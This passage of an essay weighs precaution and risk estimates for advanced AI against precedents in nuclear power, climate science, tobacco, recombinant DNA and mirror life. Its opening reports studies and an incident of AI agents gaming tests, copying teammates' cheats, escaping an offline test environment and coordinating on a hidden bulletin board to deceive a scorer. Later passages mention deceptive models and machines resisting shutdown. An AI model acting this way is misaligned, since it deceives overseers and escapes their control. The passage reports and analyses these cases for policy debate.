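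How often agents cheat also depends on their surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

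This is a common-cause failure. Suppose two agents work on the same job, and the job goes badly wrong only if both cheat. If each cheats 2 per cent of the time independently, both will cheat in 0.04 per cent of jobs. If the second cheats 44 per cent of the time after seeing the first do so, the figure is

0.02 × 0.44 = 0.88 per cent

which is 22 times as high. Having one AI system check another may not solve the problem either. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they had seen.

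Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, by Faisal's account, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. One incident cannot show how often such escapes happen, and this one came nowhere near causing an extinction. But it is a good reason to take the escape of AI agents seriously as a plausible threat, and to doubt barriers that depend on agents not cooperating.

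Incident reports from ordinary users are harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. There is also no count of how often people used agents without trouble, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports, just as they could not calculate one from a list of reactor accidents without knowing the number of reactor-years.

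### Risk assessment adapted to AI

Several groups are trying to build the missing event trees. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) replaces the engineer's list of components with a list of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace paths forward from each aspect to possible harms, and backward from each harm to what would make it possible. They then place each risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability, and record their assumptions. This makes the search for harms more systematic, which was also one of the more useful results of risk assessment for reactors, but the bands still depend on the assessors' judgment.

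Murray and colleagues proposed another method in 2025, which Jackson and colleagues describe, for estimating how much AI adds to a familiar danger such as cybercrime. The analyst uses past records to estimate how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage the attacks do. Experts then judge how much an AI system with a given test score would change each number. Suppose criminals attempt a five-step attack 1,000 times a year, with a 50 per cent chance of completing each step. About 31 attacks will succeed. If AI raises the chance of completing each step by two-fifths, to 70 per cent, about 168 will succeed, more than five times as many.

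Some of this can be checked because cyberattacks happen often, but as criminals adopt AI, it becomes harder to find out how well they would have done without it. Test scores are also weak evidence about the individual steps, because they show that a system has an ability, not how likely anyone is to use it successfully.

Jackson and some of her colleagues have proposed a third method, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. It can represent failures that depend on each other, so it avoids multiplying probabilities as if the failures were independent. However, each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows in an effect's table. An effect with ten such causes needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgment. The standard version also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders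 responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues call the field "nascent" and do not claim that any of these methods can yet produce reliable odds. The methods are most promising for misuse that resembles past crimes. They can be based on much less evidence when the danger is a system that acts against its developers in an unprecedented way.

### Acceptable odds of extinction

Russell has compared the odds of a nuclear meltdown that people accept with the odds of extinction that AI executives give. He makes the comparison most fully in his December 2025 interview with Whitworth. In *Germansplaining*, Koch describes a Munich talk in which Russell gave a somewhat different version. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes a third version, from testimony he gave on 2 December 2025 for a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

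| Version | Acceptable meltdown risk | Acceptable extinction risk | How far AI exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 100,000 to a million times |
| Munich talk | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 100 million | 10 million times |
| Testimony | Not quoted | 1 in 100 million per year | Not quoted |

The last column differs partly because of the units. Dividing a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the limit of 1 in 100 million gives 10 million, as in the Munich talk, but the 10 per cent is a total risk and the limit is a risk per year. If the 10 per cent is spread over 10 to 100 years, the annual risk is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or 100,000 to a million times the limit. This may be how Russell got the range in the interview.

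His figures for meltdowns are stricter than actual practice, since the NRC's target for core damage is only 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This hardly affects his conclusion, because an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent would still be ten times the target for core damage, which is a far less serious outcome than extinction.

The 10 per cent figure is the weak part of the comparison. In Whitworth's article, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, Musk at 20 and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10. Inside an AI company, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, while almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk from a plane or a reactor. Fermi's 10 per cent was also shorthand of this kind. When a lawyer asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable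 way to put a percentage on the risk, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from.

Russell's testimony contains a better argument, which does not depend on the 10 per cent figure. He said that the executives and experts had given the public no reason to believe that the risk was close to 1 in 100 million. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists produced several arguments that it could not destroy the Earth, each meant to hold if the others failed. AI developers have no comparable argument that puts an upper limit on the risk from superintelligent systems. Russell wants the law to require developers to demonstrate safety before release, as it does for nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He concedes that "safe" is too vague a requirement, and would start with proofs that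 a system will not do certain things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. A system could meet these requirements and still be dangerous, so the proofs would show less than a collider safety report was meant to show.

Stuart Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Farmer's curve set such limits for releases of radioactive iodine. A government could draw a similar curve for AI now, since the limits are value judgments, but nobody could yet show whether a given system falls within them.

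### Unreliable odds and resilience

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these probabilities at all. They consider three possible bases for such an estimate. There are no past cases similar enough to supply a frequency, and there is no well-tested theory from which to calculate the odds, as there is for an asteroid impact. The third basis is forecasters' judgment, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong general record gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

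This is a strong objection to quoting an executive's 10 per cent as though it were a measurement, and it resembles Hanauer's complaint about "fake probabilities" in reactor licensing. It applies equally to claims that the risk is negligible. Both tournament medians are far above Russell's limit. Even 0.38 per cent spread over 78 years is about 1 in 20,000 per year, some 5,000 times the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that exceeding a limit means little if the forecasts have no foundation.

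*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience, meaning policies that would reduce harm under many futures, such as better cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Nuclear regulators reached a similar conclusion after Fukushima, when they required plants to keep portable pumps. Resilience is a form of precaution that does not require an estimate of how likely a disaster is, so it is a good policy for people who cannot agree on one.

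Resilience is less useful if people can't recover from the first serious failure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (making a system pursue what people intend), Axios reports. If he is right, people will have no chance to learn from the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The disagreement over resilience is therefore mostly about how AI will develop, and only partly about how cautious to be.

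Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a milder position, advising policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent risks because AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity. It accepts that protection against such a system will eventually be needed. Russell answered this kind of argument in 2019. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, because nobody knows how long it would take. OpenAI itself now doubts that there is much time. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes its view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

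### Nuclear power as a warning against regulation

Other critics accept the nuclear precedent but draw the opposite lesson. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), blames the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to German policy on air pollution in the 1970s, so he is wrong to say it was invented to stop nuclear power. But the estimates of deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its reactors give his larger point some support. Excessive caution about AI could likewise delay medical treatments and safer cars.

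In the threshold formula, these critics are arguing that *F*, the cost of a false alarm, is large. Suppose that delaying an advanced AI system by a year would cost a million lives that it would have saved, that releasing it now might kill all eight billion people, and that a year's delay would remove the danger. Delay is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

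If the delay would remove only a tenth of the danger, the threshold rises to 1 in 800. Both thresholds are much higher than Russell's 1 in 100 million, which does not account for benefits. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

So Andreessen's side has a good argument against a very strict limit, but a poor one against acting on a probability of 10 per cent, which would be 80 times even the second threshold. To reject precaution on these grounds, a critic has to argue that the probability is small or that the proposed delay would not help. The history of nuclear power cannot establish either. It shows that people can regulate a technology too heavily and that companies and regulators can overlook an existing flood calculation.

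### Evidence-based AI policy

Since 2025 much of this dispute has been about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to disclose, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it left its alarming 1965 accident study unpublished.

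Casper and his co-authors therefore want the first regulations to produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. This is a sensible place to start under the threshold formula. If AI turns out to be safe, a reporting requirement will have done far less harm than a ban, so a government needs much less evidence to justify requiring reports.

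Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They place more emphasis on what counts as credible evidence, but agree that a demand for evidence should not become an excuse for inaction. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to be more open, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Narayanan is a co-author, so scepticism about extinction forecasts is evidently compatible with wanting some regulation now.

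The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, so governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The report also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and recommends several layers of safeguards because each has weaknesses. AEC staff said something similar about reactors in 1972, though they could test each layer against known physics.

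Governments have agreed on some ways to collect evidence but not on how much risk to accept. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so each company decides how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

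## Why technical communities resist precaution

Companies that want to decide for themselves how much AI risk to accept can cite experts who think the danger is imaginary. Experts in other fields have also resisted alarming conclusions about their subject, or precautions against their own work, as Fermi did in 1939. Critics blame scientific habits, loyalty to the field or money, while the experts usually say that the danger is implausible or the precaution too burdensome. How to persuade them depends on which explanation is right. Experts who demand too much proof need an argument about how much is enough, and those who find a danger implausible need evidence that it is real.

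### Erring on the side of least drama

Researchers guard mainly against false positives, so they may be slow to accept a hazard even if nobody has paid or pressured them to doubt it. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for this habit among climate scientists, whom sceptics accuse of exaggerating. They collected earlier comparisons between observations and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

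| IPCC report | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature | Rose less than projected |
| 1990 | Sea level | Rose less than the middle projection |
| 2001 | Temperature | Rose 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range |
| 2001 | Sea level | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, against a projection of under 2 mm |
| 2007 | Summer sea ice in the Arctic | Shrank faster than in the worst case |

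Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists lean towards understatement. For example, none of the IPCC's projections had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, which would make warming worse. They suggest that scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, and so demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". It goes beyond ordinary caution about new results, which would make a scientist equally suspicious of surprisingly high and surprisingly low estimates of sea-level rise.

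One example is the IPCC's treatment of the ice sheets in 2007. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than in the available models. The IPCC assumed that ice flow would stay close to its recent rate and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. It could instead have given rough estimates of what the faster changes might add, or presented its total as a probable lower limit. Individual scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres. Several scientists who worked on the report said in interviews that they had made the best judgment they could at the time, and they may have been right about what belonged in a scientific assessment. But an official planning a sea wall needed to know how high the sea could rise, and the range left out the faster ice flow that could raise it most.

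Scientists had also seen colleagues attacked for raising a false alarm. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds on which the ozone-destroying reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry was correct, and in the cold winter of 2010–11 the Arctic lost enough ozone to form a hole like some of those over Antarctica. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

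Political pressure cannot be the whole explanation. In the 1980s many geologists showed the same reluctance towards the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though nobody had a stake in the answer. One palaeontologist wrote in 1982 that his colleagues would favour whichever hypothesis fitted the data with "minimum astonishment".

The evidence about predictions is weaker than it looks, because it covers only a few quantities, the studies use overlapping data, and some of the comparisons span little more than a decade. The IPCC does better in a longer comparison. In 1996 it projected almost 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over 30 years, and satellites have measured 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so errors in the other direction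 must have offset part of the shortfall.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for least drama "weak tea". He thinks the examples show that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate, and so would leave out a poorly understood process whether or not it was alarming. He also points to scientists who made dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, by doing little more than extending a curve. He criticised them for the lack of physics, not for the drama. He complains that the theory is hard to refute because reticent scientists will not admit to being reticent.

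Some scientists did admit it, however. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and her colleagues that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports. Stefan Rahmstorf, who led the study of the 2001 projections, replied to Schmidt that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions, and that they are ridiculed and lose credibility. He added that authors who must all agree on a text tend to settle on the least that everyone accepts. This seems the most convincing version of the theory. It applies to committees more than to individuals, and it fits the case of the ice sheets well.

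### Loyalty to the field

AI researchers are often happy to make dramatic claims about AI's benefits, so a preference for restrained claims does not explain the resistance Russell met when he warned about its risks. In his 2019 article, Russell lists arguments against worrying that he had read or heard at conferences. Some people told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Others said that no machine had ever killed millions of people, so none would. TEPCO made a similar inference from the lack of any recorded large earthquake off Fukushima. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by this reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, even though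 people have power over them.

Russell was most surprised by a report in which prominent AI researchers wrote, without giving an argument, that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against anything that looks like an attack on it.

This is a guess about motives, and Russell's only evidence is that the arguments were weak. He does not say how many of his colleagues used them. People also argue badly when they have thought only briefly about a question they consider silly.

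Robert Atkinson's campaign against AI "alarmists" is better evidence that money plays a part, because he raised the issue of funding himself. In 2015 he was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think-tank that gives an annual Luddite Award for opposition to innovation. That December it nominated people who warned of an "artificial intelligence apocalypse", along with opponents of genetically modified food and states that had banned red-light cameras. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) quotes Atkinson, who feared that such warnings "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI. He asked what legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

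Three days later Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the supposed Luddites included Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and by implication Alan Turing. Thousands of AI researchers had signed open letters supporting work on beneficial AI and opposing autonomous weapons. They wrote that the aim was to let AI research continue, not to slow it down, and noted that investment in AI had grown during the debate. The "alarmists" still won the award in January, with 27 per cent of a public vote. According to ITIF (2016), Atkinson then said that he did not think Musk or Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that they had given "aid and comfort" to people who were.

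Atkinson's prediction about funding was wrong, because companies and investors have since put far more money into AI. He correctly expected demands for restrictions, because ten years later Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. But the exchange is weak evidence of why researchers resist precaution, since ITIF is a think tank and the AI researchers who took part were mostly on the other side. The open letters also do not show that their signatories feared a catastrophe, since someone could support both causes without expecting AI to kill everyone.

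### How many AI researchers dismiss the danger

Surveys suggest outright dismissal is a minority view. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

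These numbers are not careful estimates. When Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked other respondents for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

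In 2025 Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This supports Russell's complaint that many sceptics have not engaged with the argument. However, people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their unfamiliarity could result from their scepticism.

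If the surveys are roughly right, many AI researchers think there is a serious chance of disaster but continue to work on AI. They may believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that others would build the same systems if they stopped. People can agree that a risk is ten per cent and still disagree about what to do, as Rabi and Fermi did.

### The tobacco company that wanted sound science

Planning documents show why Philip Morris demanded more proof that secondhand smoke was harmful. In October 1993 the public relations firm APCO Associates set out how to introduce a new group, The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), in its *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993). TASSC would encourage the public to question scientific studies "from the grassroots up" and lay the groundwork for a campaign to "assist Philip Morris with its issues". The launch,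 priced at about $59,000 in its cheapest version, would start outside Washington and New York, where the planners thought reporters were less likely to challenge the group's claims. The planners would also train TASSC's spokespeople and supply members with wording for newspaper articles.

Philip Morris also tried to change the rules of epidemiology. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found in company documents that it had adapted a chemical industry proposal called "Good Epidemiology Practices", according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001). Its version would have recognised a health risk only above a threshold, which was higher than the risk scientists had found for second-hand smoke. Between 1994 and 2000, seminars that appeared independent but were all connected to Philip Morris promoted these practices in the United States,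 Britain, the European Union and China.

A rule that counts only exposures that at least double the risk is much worse than a demand for strong evidence. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year in a population, and secondhand smoke raises that number by a quarter. The smoke then causes 250 extra deaths a year, and a large enough study could establish this almost beyond doubt. But no study of any size would satisfy the rule, because the smoke does not double the risk.

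The campaign is strong evidence that a company will use a respectable scientific norm to protect its sales. The slogan was useful to Philip Morris because scientists do value rigour, and someone at one of those seminars could sincerely favour higher standards without knowing who was behind the seminars. It is therefore hard to tell commercial resistance from scientific resistance by what people say. Two signs are whether they apply the same standard when the evidence suits them and whether any obtainable evidence could meet it.

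### Disagreement about the danger and the remedy

Some people resist precaution for the reasons they give, which may include doubts that the danger is plausible. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said that AI systems "will not have these destructive 'emotions' unless we build these emotions into them". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of a goal without "understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans". Russell replies to LeCun that a machine would resist being switched off because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal. He replies to Brooks that a machine could understand the problems without treating them as a reason to stop. Tests of real systems can provide evidence for or against these claims about how machines would behave, but an accusation of tribalism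 does not help decide between them.

Schmidt makes the same kind of objection about the climate. He rules out an imminent methane release large enough to seriously affect the global climate, because there isn't that much methane available and the Arctic has been warmer in the past without such a release. He thinks dismissing plausible worst cases makes them more likely, but dwelling on impossible ones is "a massive drain of mental energy and focus". A precautionary assessor should welcome this objection, because a plausibility filter is supposed to exclude impossible cases.

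Others object to what would be lost by slowing down. In a June 2016 report, ITIF argued that the cost of developing AI more slowly "would be enormous", including lower income growth and slower progress in health care. Like Andreessen's argument, this one concerns the harm a false alarm would do, and it deserves an answer whatever one thinks of the Luddite Award. However, ITIF also described AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors". If that were true, there would be no catastrophe to weigh against these losses, so ITIF's case also depends largely on catastrophe being implausible.

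People also disagree about who should decide how to respond to a risk. The *Washington Times* complained in 1992 that NASA's warning served "a decidedly non-scientific end: public policy". This is a weak objection to issuing a warning, because officials cannot act on a hazard that nobody mentions. But scientists can overstep in how they present a hazard. Some people argue that climate scientists should play down the worst cases because fear discourages the public from acting, while others want scientists to be more frightening. Schmidt rejects both strategies, saying that nobody knows what effect they would have and that the question lies "far outside the expertise of any individual climate scientist or communicator". In his view, scientists should say what they think is true and let others decide what to do, which is close to the textbook division between risk assessment and risk management.

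### When reputation favours caution

NASA became more guarded because a false alarm had damaged its credibility. Percy Bridgman had the opposite worry in March 1946, when he wrote to Bethe about the planned underwater bomb test. Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he told Bethe that to an outsider the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak". He was less afraid that the sea would explode than that the public would find out how flimsy the safety argument had been and turn against science. The result could be "suppression of all scientific freedom and the destruction of science itself".

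NASA and Bridgman both wanted to protect the standing of science, but they disagreed about which kind of mistake would harm it more. The same motive can therefore lead researchers to ask for precaution or to resist it, so the critics' claim that researchers are defending their field does not by itself explain the resistance.

Molecular biologists asked for precaution in the 1970s, after they had learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards, and researchers generally complied. The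 following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments and resume most of the other work, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged more dangerous. The safeguards included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

Nobody had shown that any of these experiments would hurt anyone. The biologists, like other scientists, had been trained to avoid false positives, but they still acted on a plausible threat, so that training does not prevent precaution. It probably helped that the pause lasted only months, that most researchers could then do the work they wanted, and that few companies had money at stake. Genentech, one of the first businesses built on the new technique, was not founded until 1976.

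The scientists at Asilomar also had reputational and self-interested reasons to be cautious. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants expected politicians to impose rules if they did not write their own. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, opposed restrictions at the meeting. The scientists accepted limits on their work but kept control of the agenda, and critics have since complained that the organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

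### Mirror life

Some biologists have asked their colleagues to give up research towards mirror bacteria altogether. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond. Mirror bacteria might also have no natural predators, which could let them spread even where usable nutrients are scarce, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

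Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and testing the whole scenario would mean creating the danger. The scientists instead examined its parts, such as what immune systems can detect and what the bacteria could eat. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some signatories of the warning describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research who do not call for bans lightly. They want work towards mirror life to stop unless "compelling evidence emerges showing that mirror bacteria do not pose unacceptable risks". This puts the burden of proof on the proponent, as the Wingspread statement did, but only for one narrow kind of research.

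The warning about mirror life has met little open resistance. At a 2025 conference held 50 years after Asilomar, no one argued that the potential benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea, but also reports that preventing it is proving harder than people might think. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long, and warns against relying on countermeasures.

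The remaining argument is mostly about where research should stop. Those who issued the warning want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks them down slowly and they could make good medicines. Mirror ribosomes, which would assemble mirror proteins, are a harder case because they could make such medicines much easier to produce but would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. The agreement will first be seriously tested if mirror ribosomes become profitable, since researchers have had to give up very little so far and the signatories did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

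In both cases, people inside the field raised the alarm, they could describe a plausible mechanism, and the precaution required little sacrifice from most of their colleagues. The precautions now proposed for AI would require far more sacrifice from companies and researchers. That may explain much of the difference between the fields, but two examples of restraint cannot show which condition matters most. A small sacrifice is evidently not enough to secure restraint, since Fermi and Joliot resisted delaying publication, which threatened little except their claim to priority.

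### What a motive can prove

Explaining why someone holds a view does not refute the view. The evidence that second-hand smoke causes cancer came from studies of people who had breathed it, not from Philip Morris's wish to sell cigarettes.

People also attribute alarm to self-interest. Climate sceptics say that scientists exaggerate to attract attention and research money. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes a similar charge against AI companies, whose claims that human-level AI is close are "central to their sales pitch for investment". People employed to study catastrophes also have an interest in others taking those risks seriously. Any of these explanations might be true of a particular person, and the climate could still be warming or AI could still be dangerous. Such explanations are also easy to invent. A sceptic might attribute the theory of least drama to environmentalist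 funding, but a programme supported by the oil company BP partly funded that research.

Motives do matter to someone who has to rely on an expert's word because they cannot check the argument. Suppose this person thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that a technology is dangerous, and hears from one of the experts in the table. The second and third columns give the chance that each expert will call the technology safe. An expert who does not call it safe issues a warning. The last two columns give the person's probability of danger after they hear the expert's verdict.

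| Expert | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Probability of danger after "safe" | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 90% | 20% | 2.4% | 47% |
| Inclined to reassure | 95% | 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| Inclined to warn | 20% | 5% | 2.7% | 12% |

When an expert who is inclined to reassure says that the technology is safe, that is weak evidence of safety, so it is a mistake to treat an industry's denial as a sign of guilt. Likewise, a warning from someone inclined to warn is weak evidence of danger, but it does not make safety more likely.

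Experts are much more informative when they speak against their inclination. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had once hoped to create them, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously even before reading the technical case. Schmidt's dismissal of a methane catastrophe is similarly persuasive because he regards climate change as a serious danger. An AI executive who warns of extinction is harder to place in the table, since the warning might bring in regulators or investors.
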